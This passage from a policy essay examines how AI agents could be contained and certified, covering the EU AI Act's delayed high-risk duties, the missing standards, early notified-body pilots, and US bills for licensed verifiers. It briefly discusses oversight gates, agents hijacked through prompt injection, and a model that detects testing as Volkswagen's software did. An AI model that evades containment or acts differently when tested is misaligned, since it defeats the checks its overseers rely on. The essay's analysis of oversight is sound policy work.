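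The hospital's refill agent is harder to classify. If it counts as a medical device that a notified body must assess, it is high-risk. If it only helps staff with paperwork, it may fall outside the high-risk rules, although a bad draft could do the same harm in either case. The booking agent that reschedules scans is probably outside the rules too, but Annex III lists the triage of emergency patients, so letting the agent decide which emergency cases to see first would probably make it high-risk.

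### The new dates

None of the duties for high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

The Commission had proposed to start the duties some months after it confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, but no later than those two dates. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, so the duties will begin even if the standards aren't ready.

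The case for delay rests mainly on those missing standards. According to the regulation's recitals, the old date would have added costs that were hard to justify, because standards, guidance and national authorities were all late. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, insisted that the EU was not backing away from its rules and wanted the supporting documents in place first. Banks welcomed the extra time, though from August they still had to tell customers when they were dealing with a chatbot (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*).

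But the delay means people will spend another sixteen months applying for jobs and loans through systems that nobody has had to assess under the Act. TRT World cites reports that large American and European technology firms had lobbied for easier rules. Postponing a deadline because preparations are late also gives everyone involved a reason to expect another postponement.

The delay also permanently exempts more systems. The high-risk duties apply to a system already on the market when they begin only if its design later changes significantly. Selling one unit before that date is enough to exempt later units of the same design. If the loan company sells its agent to a single bank in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design to other banks for years without an assessment. Systems meant for public authorities lose this exemption on 2 August 2030, but the loan agent isn't one of them.

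Some delay was probably unavoidable, because companies can't follow standards that don't exist. The exemption for existing systems is harder to defend, because it rewards a provider for rushing a product out before the deadline and then for leaving the design alone even when it could be made safer. Agents change so often that many will lose the exemption anyway, but the provider first judges whether a change is significant enough to end it.

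### One standard so far

A provider that follows a harmonised standard gets a *presumption of conformity* with the requirements the standard covers. The Commission requested standards for high-risk AI in May 2023. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the European standards bodies missed the first deadline in April 2025 and an extended one that August. They had already told Euronews (2025) in the spring that the work would run into 2026.

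The first standard completed was EN 18286 (prEN 18286 in draft). It specifies how a provider in any sector should set up and maintain its quality management system (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). The standards bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission cited it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. All the other standards for high-risk systems were still in development later that month.

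ISO/IEC 42001 certification doesn't give the same presumption. According to Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the international standard was not fully aligned with the Act.

The loan company can therefore get a presumption that its procedures are adequate, but not that its agent is accurate or secure. It can still comply without standards by producing its own evidence and arguing that the evidence is good enough, though under internal control the company itself judges whether it is.

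### BSI's biometric pilot

Notified bodies are also late. To become one, a certifier usually obtains accreditation, and then a national authority must designate it for particular types of system. DEKRA (2026), a German testing company, announced on 10 March that it was the first body accredited for biometric AI under the Act. Two weeks later, BSI (2026) announced a temporary accreditation from the Dutch accreditation council, which had also accredited DEKRA. Biometric Update reported that neither had announced a designation by mid-October.

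BSI began offering assessments as a pilot before a member state had designated it. Its assessors follow the Annex VII procedure, reviewing the provider's technical documentation and quality management system and, where applicable, the model's capabilities and the datasets. BSI says a positive result leads to two documents, one for the technical documentation and one for the quality management system. Until BSI is designated, the service can only help a provider prepare for the formal assessment, not replace it.

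Such a pilot can help a maker of face-recognition cameras find gaps in its documentation a year before the deadline, and it gives BSI's staff practice on real systems. But a buyer may see BSI's name and assume the legal assessment is complete. BSI's assessors also have few standards to work from, so they have to decide for themselves what level of robustness is "appropriate", and DEKRA's assessors might decide differently.

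Regulation 2026/1744 tries to let notified bodies start assessing AI sooner. Where the product law allows it, a body that already assesses medical devices or toys can make a single application to cover AI too. Under some conditions, such bodies may also assess the AI in their usual products before they are designated under the Act, but they must apply for designation by 28 January 2028, about six months before the duties for products begin. The recitals describe this interim power as lasting eighteen months, but the article sets only the application deadline, so it is unclear what happens to a body whose application is still pending in February 2028.

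The regulation also lists codes for the types of AI a notified body may assess. The last code covers "other emerging AI technologies", including agents. A body assessing an agent that identifies faces might therefore need one code for biometric identification and another for agents. The codes could prevent a specialist in image software from assessing an agent's permissions, but they don't specify what a competent assessor should test in an agent.

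The AI Office is responsible for any third-party assessment of a biometric system when the company that sells it, or another company in its group, also developed the general-purpose model inside it. The AI Office must assign the work to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf. The Commission can take the work away from a body that does it badly. This arrangement partly resembles the Gujarat reforms because the Commission assigns the work, but the provider still pays the notified body directly.

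### What the Act requires of enforced limits

No article of the Act requires a containment layer. Several set requirements that a containment layer could help to meet:

| Requirement | What the provider must do | What enforced limits could contribute | Who sets the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Reduce risks until those that remain are acceptable, and test against thresholds fixed in advance | Evidence that the agent cannot take certain harmful actions | The provider |
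| Human oversight (Article 14) | Let people monitor the system, override it and stop it | A gate that holds an action until someone approves it | Mostly the provider |
| Accuracy (Article 15) | Reach an appropriate level and declare it in the instructions | Very little | The provider |
| Robustness (Article 15) | Make the system resilient to errors and faults | A safe refusal when a check fails | The provider, until a standard exists |
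| Cybersecurity (Article 15) | Protect the system against attacks, including poisoned data and inputs designed to fool the model | A limit on what a hijacked agent can do | The provider, until a standard exists |

Article 9 comes closest to requiring a measurable level of containment. It requires thresholds to be set before testing, which auditors need, but the Act requires only that those thresholds suit the system's purpose. One company might tolerate unauthorised access to a credit file once in 1,000 applications and another once in a million, and neither figure would clearly break the law.

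Article 15 is looser still. The European Commission's *Article 15* page summarises it as requiring an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, with technical solutions that fit the system's risks and context. Article 13 requires the instructions to state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity to which the provider tested the system, but the Act requires metrics only for accuracy. A bank could therefore learn from the instructions that the loan agent predicts defaults correctly 91% of the time, but find no figure for how often an attacker can make it send a customer's file to the wrong address. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions.

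Some high-risk systems also fall under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements. If such a system meets that law's essential requirements, authorities will treat it as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements to the extent that the provider's declaration covers them. This saves providers duplicate work, but it may not help much with prompt injection, which can work without a flaw in the conventional code.

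The Act sets a number only for systems that identify people at a distance. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. Software can enforce that rule by withholding a match until two different accounts have confirmed it. An auditor could check the records for matches that went through with only one confirmation, but could not check whether the second person had looked at the photograph.

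The general wording is useful because the same articles have to cover exam-marking software, medical scanners and loan agents, and a limit on tool calls would be irrelevant to a scanner that has no tools. A figure written into the law in 2024 might also be outdated by now. Lawmakers expected the standards to supply the detail, and the forthcoming standards on robustness and cybersecurity may at least set common test methods.

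For now, two companies that sell loan agents could both complete internal control, sign the declaration and put the same CE marking on their products, even if they use different safeguards to keep their agents out of other customers' files. One might use separate software that checks every request, while the other relies on a sentence in the prompt. The second company would be taking a legal risk, because a regulator might later decide that a prompt was not an appropriate safeguard.

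## Who could define acceptable containment

The same CE marking can cover very different safeguards, partly because nobody has specified how reliably an agent must stay within its limits. A containment standard would have to specify this, much as a lift standard specifies a stopping distance. Several bodies could try to write one.

### What the standard would have to contain

The standard would first have to sort agents by the harm they could do if their limits failed. A single action may do little damage, but an agent can repeat it thousands of times before anyone notices. Let *c* be the largest loss from one action, *r* the most actions the agent can take in an hour, and *t* the hours until someone stops it. The total loss is then at most

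*L* = *c* × *r* × *t*

Suppose a shop's agent can issue refunds of up to €200 each, at up to 500 an hour. If it goes wrong at 8 p.m. on a Friday and nobody notices until 8 a.m. on Monday, the shop could lose €200 × 500 × 60 = €6 million. If a containment layer also caps total refunds at €5,000 in any 24 hours, the most the shop could lose over the weekend is €15,000.

The cap seems to make a dangerous agent fairly harmless, but only if the cap works. Evidence about the containment layer therefore has to meet the standard for a €6 million loss, even though evidence about the rest of the agent only has to meet the standard for a €15,000 loss.

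Money is a poor measure for the refill agent, because a shop can usually recover a refund but nobody can undo an injury to a foetus. A standard with four classes might look like this:

| Worst effect if the limits fail | Example | Evidence about the limits | Records | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor and easily undone | Booking meeting rooms | The supplier's own tests | The agent's log | Repair at the next update |
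| Costly but reversible | Issuing refunds | An outside review of the layer's code and settings, with attempts to get round it | A second log that the agent can't write | Switch off the tool and tell customers |
| Serious or irreversible harm to individuals | Drafting refills | A proof about the layer's rules, and outside tests for other routes to the prescribing system | A log that the supplier doesn't control, with checks for missing entries | Suspend the agent, trace the patients and tell the regulator |
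| Many deaths, or the loss of an essential service | Switching parts of a power grid | All of the above, plus a second, independent layer and a physical way to disconnect the agent | A live copy for the regulator | Suspend every installation of the same design |

For every class, the supplier would also have to state the scope boundary and the trusted base. Otherwise it could submit a proof about 200 lines of code and leave out the operating system that code runs on. The standard would list the changes that reopen the assessment, such as a new tool or a new group of patients.

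Engineers could write most of the definition of acceptable containment. The hardest part is deciding what failure rate to tolerate in each class, because that depends on how much risk patients or borrowers should have to bear.

### Common Criteria

Governments and companies have used the *Common Criteria*, an international standard (ISO/IEC 15408), to grade the security of computer products since the 1990s. The standard is based partly on American criteria that built on Anderson's reference monitor.

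A *protection profile* sets out the security requirements for a type of product, such as a firewall or a smart card. It lists the threats the product must resist and the conditions in which people will use it. A manufacturer then writes a *security target*, which states which parts of its product the evaluation covers, and an approved laboratory evaluates them. There are seven *evaluation assurance levels*. At level 1 the laboratory mainly tests whether the functions work, at level 4 it also reviews the design and some of the source code, and level 7 requires a formally verified design.

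A higher level means that the evaluators examined the product more thoroughly, not that the product is more secure. In 2002 Microsoft obtained a level 4 certificate for Windows 2000. The profile it used assumed a well-managed system facing casual attempts to break in, so the certificate gave little assurance to a company worried about determined attackers.

Protection profiles would transfer well to agents. A profile for prescribing agents could require that the layer check every draft, that the agent hold no password for the prescribing system, and that the rules still work when an attacker controls the model. Hospitals could then compare suppliers against the same requirements, and suppliers could no longer choose an evaluation scope that favors their own products.

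The assurance levels suit the containment layer but not the model inside the agent. At the higher levels, evaluators trace each requirement through the design to the code, and nobody can trace a requirement such as "notice a pregnancy" to particular weights. Evaluations can also take many months, and the supplier may have replaced the model by then. The American scheme has dropped the levels and writes specific tests into each profile, so that different laboratories get comparable results.

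### Software levels in aviation

Aircraft makers choose the level of effort by asking what would happen if the software failed. The industry standard DO-178C attaches a number of objectives to each answer:

| Level | Effect of a failure | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: it could destroy the aircraft | 71 |
| B | Hazardous: it could seriously or fatally injure a few people | 69 |
| C | Major: it adds significantly to the crew's workload | 62 |
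| D | Minor | 26 |
| E | None | 0 |

At level A, testers must show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. Suppose the refill agent's layer allows a draft if the drug is listed, the quantity is permitted and the last visit was recent. The testers need one case in which all three conditions hold, and three more in which a different one fails each time. A rule with *n* conditions of this kind needs *n* + 1 tests, compared with 2ⁿ to test every combination.

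Checking that tests run every line of code works for a containment layer, but it would show almost nothing about a language model. The program that runs a model performs the same arithmetic whether the question is about lisinopril or train times, so one question may run nearly every line.

Aviation engineers can also assign a lower level to a complicated function if an independent monitor stops its failures from endangering the aircraft, but the monitor then has to meet the stricter level. This is the same reasoning as in the refund example, and it is probably the most useful idea a containment standard could borrow.

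### Biosafety levels

American guidance for laboratories describes four biosafety levels. At level 1, staff may handle harmless strains of *E. coli* on an open bench. Level 3, for work with tuberculosis bacteria, adds ventilation that draws air into the laboratory, and level 4, for Ebola, requires pressurised suits or sealed cabinets. The guidance combines barriers around the microbe, barriers around the room, and rules for the staff, so that a single failure, such as a torn glove, doesn't cause an outbreak.

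A laboratory chooses a containment level by assessing both the microbe and the work. Growing large volumes of a bacterium may call for tighter containment than testing a single sample. The guidance is advisory, but funding conditions and other rules put considerable pressure on laboratories to follow it, which is an encouraging precedent for a voluntary standard for AI agents.

Anthropic loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels on this system. The levels tie the company's safeguards to how dangerous a model's abilities are, so a hospital can't use them to determine whether a particular agent stays within its limits.

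The analogy weakens because most of a microbe's danger is inherent, and a laboratory can look it up. A model that only books meeting rooms becomes much more dangerous when somebody connects it to a power grid. Attackers can also send an agent new instructions, which they can't do with a microbe. A containment level therefore has to be based on the agent as installed, including its tools and permissions, rather than on the model alone.

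### Regulators of particular industries

Sector regulators have the most legal power. Within their fields, they can keep a device off the market, ground an aircraft, order a bank to change its controls or refuse a reactor a licence. They also know what failures cost. Their guidance on AI varies a lot in how much it has to do with agents:

| Field | Guidance | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | The FDA's draft of January 2025 covers the design, testing and monitoring of AI in devices. | No separate requirements |
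| Medicines | The FDA's draft of January 2025 on evidence for drug approvals grades an AI model by its influence on a decision and the consequences of a wrong one. A European draft of July 2025 covers AI in drug manufacturing. | The European draft would keep generative AI out of critical manufacturing steps, and with it most current agents. |
| Aviation | The FAA's 2024 roadmap separates AI that stops learning before use from AI that keeps learning. Europe's aviation agency proposed detailed requirements in November 2025. | The European proposal covers AI that assists people or works alongside them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. |
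| Banking | Singapore's central bank proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025. | Covered explicitly |
| Nuclear power | The British, American and Canadian regulators published joint principles in September 2024, which consider an AI system's autonomy together with the consequences of its failure. | Autonomy in general, with no specific requirements for agents |

A containment standard needs something close to the drug regulators' approach to consequences. The FDA's draft is less demanding when an AI model supplies one of five pieces of evidence for a minor decision than when the model alone decides which patients in a trial can go home without monitoring. On that scale, an agent that acts without review would face strict requirements.

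Bank supervisors may be the best prepared to inspect agents. American supervisors told banks in 2011 to have people independent of a model's developers challenge it, so large banks already employ staff who do this. But agents can move money, and staff who are good at checking the number a credit model produces may never have examined a network rule.

A sector regulator also has power only within its field. The FDA could probably write an excellent limit for the refill agent but might have no authority to enforce it, as with Utah's pilot.

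### Standards bodies and NIST

ISO and IEC can't compel anyone to follow their standards, which gain force when a buyer or a law refers to them, as European law does with harmonised standards. They publish the Common Criteria, which could serve as a template for a containment profile. Their AI work so far covers topics such as management systems and logging, but doesn't set a required level of containment for agents. The European standards bodies' work is tied more directly to legislation, but they have struggled to finish the standards the Commission has requested.

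Similarly, NIST can't approve or ban an agent, but companies and other standards bodies often follow its advice. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests advanced models and helps write guidance. CAISI has no formal authorization from Congress, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, so a future administration could close or redirect it fairly easily.

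In August 2026 NIST released a draft, AI 200-2, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation). The American National Standards Institute's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a four-stage method that helps an organisation build an assessment around its own objectives instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. A hospital could use it to design a good test of its refill agent. But the method doesn't supply a common pass mark, because two hospitals could follow it, choose different objectives and get results that aren't comparable.

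CAISI's draft AI 800-2, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, deals more directly with agents. It gives preliminary advice on running automated benchmarks of language models and agent systems so that the results are valid and reproducible. That would help an auditor judge a supplier's test results, but an agent's benchmark score does not show whether anything stops it from leaving its boundary.

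Two other projects come closer to a containment standard. In January 2026 CAISI asked the public how to secure AI agents. NIST is writing control overlays that adapt its catalogue of security controls to AI, and it plans overlays for single agents and for groups of agents. Federal agencies already have to use the catalogue, so an overlay that required a separate program to check every tool call could bind their AI agents without a new law.

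NIST is also trying to make standards faster to write. Under a pilot project, it collects suggestions, publishes a thorough "zero draft" and offers the result to a standards body. NIST says people have repeatedly asked for AI standards that arrive quickly and draw on many kinds of expertise, which is hard to do at once. The project's first draft covers public documentation for models and datasets, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026). A second will give a general framework for testing without focusing on specific methods.

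Containment layers would be a sensible topic for a third zero draft. Reference monitors are fifty years old, and the engineering is mature enough to standardise, which is harder to claim for tests of a model's judgement. The standards body could still change or reject the draft, and companies could ignore the resulting standard.

### The Great American AI Act

In June 2026 two members of the US House of Representatives, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a discussion draft called the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It would put CAISI into law, with $100 million a year for three years, and let it license private *independent verification organisations*. The idea resembles a 2019 proposal by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield, in which governments set the outcomes they want and license private firms to achieve them. The draft would work like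 this:

1. A would-be verifier submits a plan that covers its tests, how it will get faults corrected, and how it will keep its methods up to date.
2. CAISI's director grants a licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate.
3. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations hires a licensed verifier. It must give the verifier unredacted records and access to staff and systems.
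4. The verifier checks the developer twice a year and reports to CAISI. If it decides that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it has seven days to report this.
5. CAISI can order extra audits. It must revoke a licence if the verifier loses its independence, if its methods become obsolete, or if models it has verified turn out not to be acceptable.

Steps 4 and 5 contain two parts of a good containment standard: a response to bad news and triggers for reassessment. The draft also defines "acceptable", which the EU's AI Act leaves mostly to the provider. In the draft, safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both.

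On the simplest reading of that definition, a model passes if its expected benefits exceed its expected losses, so a more useful model can be less safe and still pass. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, an expected loss of $50 billion. It passes if its expected benefits are $100 billion, but a model with the same risk and only $20 billion of expected benefits needs better safeguards. An aircraft maker, by contrast, can't use a weaker wing because the route is popular. The people who would suffer in a disaster may also not be those who benefit from the model. CAISI could adopt a stricter reading, but the text doesn't require one.

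The draft also covers only catastrophes, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from certain kinds of conduct, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control. A refill agent that injured 200 patients by overlooking facts in their records would probably fall outside the definition.

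Verifiers would also get broad immunity. After a catastrophe, people could sue a verifier only over death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and not even then if the verifier had followed the rules. Without some protection, few firms might accept the work, since one disaster could bankrupt them. But the immunity removes most of the pressure that liability puts on auditors, leaving the threat of losing a licence as nearly the only incentive to be careful.

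The verification rules would lapse after three years unless Congress renewed them. Developers would have a year to hire their first verifier, so Congress might see only four or five rounds of reports before it had to decide whether the system worked.

### The FRONTIER Act

The sponsors introduced part of the draft as a separate bill on 23 July, as Baeza Garcia reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) moves the licensing from CAISI to a new Under Secretary of Commerce. It also narrows the group of developers that need a licensed verifier to those that had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending need only a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety framework. For that audit, the auditor and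 the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result.

Several changes improve on the June draft. A verifier's report goes to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't get it softened first. A verifier can keep its licence after a client's failure if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate repair, but the client didn't make it. Under the earlier wording, the verifier could have lost its licence because a client ignored its advice, which would have given verifiers a reason to avoid risky clients. The bill also lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), a provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and Congress would receive a yearly report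 on whether verifiers were still independent.

The thresholds are a weaker part of the bill because the Under Secretary may raise them but not lower them. If developers learn to train equally dangerous models with less computing power, those models could fall below the thresholds, which only Congress could lower.

The bill is unlikely to become law soon. The House referred it to committee the day it was introduced, and it was still there in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, as Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Unless Congress passes the bill before its term ends in January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Trahan has already begun to rewrite it. The July version would have stopped states from adding their own duties on audits and incident reports, but the revised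 version would let more protective state laws survive, according to a summary she released on 19 November. She has not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees support in both parties for rules on frontier models but expects divided government to make their scope and timing uncertain.

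### One standard or many

Technology companies mostly want a single national set of rules. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, argues that conflicting state rules are especially hard on small businesses, which may withdraw from states where compliance is too difficult (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but most of that is extra tax revenue from an assumed rise in AI use.

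A better argument for a general standard on containment is that much of the engineering is the same across sectors. Nearly identical code can check that a patient number matches the open case or that an account number matches the customer. One laboratory could test both, and a supplier that sells to hospitals and banks would pay for only one evaluation.

A shared test doesn't settle how much failure to tolerate. A layer that lets through one forbidden request in a million may be acceptable for refunds but not on a power grid. CDT adds that it is hard to predict how people will use or misuse an AI system in different settings, and that there is little agreement about which risks matter most. A single committee would probably either set a limit loose enough for every industry to meet or set no limit at all.

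Sector regulators can set that number, because they know the harm and can enforce the limit. The usual objection is that five regulators would write five versions of the same rule and compete for the same few experts. Keith reports that Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told the panel he doubts existing federal agencies have the expertise and coordination the job needs, and would prefer a more unified structure. Sector rules also leave gaps, as the refill agent shows.

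### Private verifiers and the risk of capture

Supporters of licensed verifiers think these organisations can keep up with AI better than a government department can. Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for the idea, praises the FRONTIER Act for setting one public standard without fixing a testing method in law. Verifiers would compete to improve their methods, and the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work failed in practice. Private firms can also pay salaries that attract people who would otherwise work for the developers.

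The best reply is the case of the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA has long let Boeing employees do much of its certification work. While developing the plane, Boeing made its MCAS flight-control software considerably more powerful, and key FAA officials didn't know. The software contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. The FAA formally supervised Boeing's work, but it depended on the company for its understanding of the aircraft.

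Licensed verifiers would be more independent than Boeing's own staff. But under both American texts the developer still hires the verifier, and in a market with four or five very large customers, each has a lot of influence. Verifiers might compete by being quick and agreeable. Doug Fiefia, a Republican Utah legislator, told the same panel that lawmakers there are considering how to avoid conflicts of interest when companies select and pay their auditors. Random assignment by the government, as in the Gujarat trial, would address this directly, and it would be easy to organise because there are so few developers.

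Schruers said lawmakers first need to decide what an audit would measure and against which standard. He suggested drawing on bodies such as ISO. Companies supply many of the experts on standards committees, so this could reintroduce industry influence earlier, when the committee writes the requirement. If the profile is weak, even a completely independent verifier would have to pass an agent that meets it.

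### Testing without prior approval

Some products go on sale without outside approval. American carmakers, for example, certify their own cars against federal safety standards, and the regulator buys cars, tests them and orders recalls. The same approach for agents would let suppliers release updates immediately, while an authority tested live systems and could order them switched off.

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests because their software detected the test and turned up the pollution controls. Researchers discovered the problem by measuring exhaust on the road. Approving an AI model that can detect when it is being tested could give the same false assurance.

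But it took years to discover the cheating, and the cars polluted the whole time. Recalls work tolerably well when faults are visible and somebody can repair the damage. They would suit the refund agent, because its victims can see the errors on their bank statements, but a hospital might not learn of a harmful refill for months. For agents that can cause irreversible harm, it makes more sense to require approval of the containment layer before use and keep testing the whole system afterwards. The layer rarely changes, so this needn't delay every new model.

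Approval costs more, and the expense would be hardest on small firms. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by covering only the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, as one sponsor put it in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). A containment standard couldn't exempt a six-person company that sells refill agents, because coverage would have to depend on the potential harm, not the supplier's size. Smart-card makers partly solve this problem under the Common Criteria, which let a company build on a chip that somebody else has already had certified, so that the laboratory can concentrate on what the company added. A small supplier could likewise buy a certified containment layer and pay only for a check of its own rules and connections.

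These positions are easier to combine than their supporters suggest. ISO/IEC or NIST could write one profile for containment layers, each sector regulator could assign the classes and set the tolerable failure rates, and licensed laboratories could do the testing. Technical tests could then change every few months without reopening the debate over how many dangerous failures are acceptable.

Under that arrangement, someone must still take responsibility for agents that don't clearly belong to one field. For the refill agent, that could be the FDA, the state's medical board, its pharmacy board or the hospital, and each could reasonably say that one of the others is responsible. A law could name a default authority for any agent that can cause serious or irreversible harm. The FRONTIER Act doesn't name one, because it places duties on the companies that train the largest models, and the hospital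 and its supplier may never train such a model.
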